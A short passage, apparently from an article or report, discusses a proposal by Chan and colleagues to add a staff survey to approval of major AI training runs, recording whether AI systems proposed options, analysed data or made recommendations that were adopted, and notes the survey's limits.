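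For the largest decisions, the survey may be the only practical source of evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest building it into the approval process for major training runs. Staff would say whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. The survey would cover the decision to scale up a post-training recipe, which would be too expensive for an evaluator to repeat in full for every new model. But it wouldn't show whether the decisions were good, and companies would probably consider the answers too sensitive to publish.
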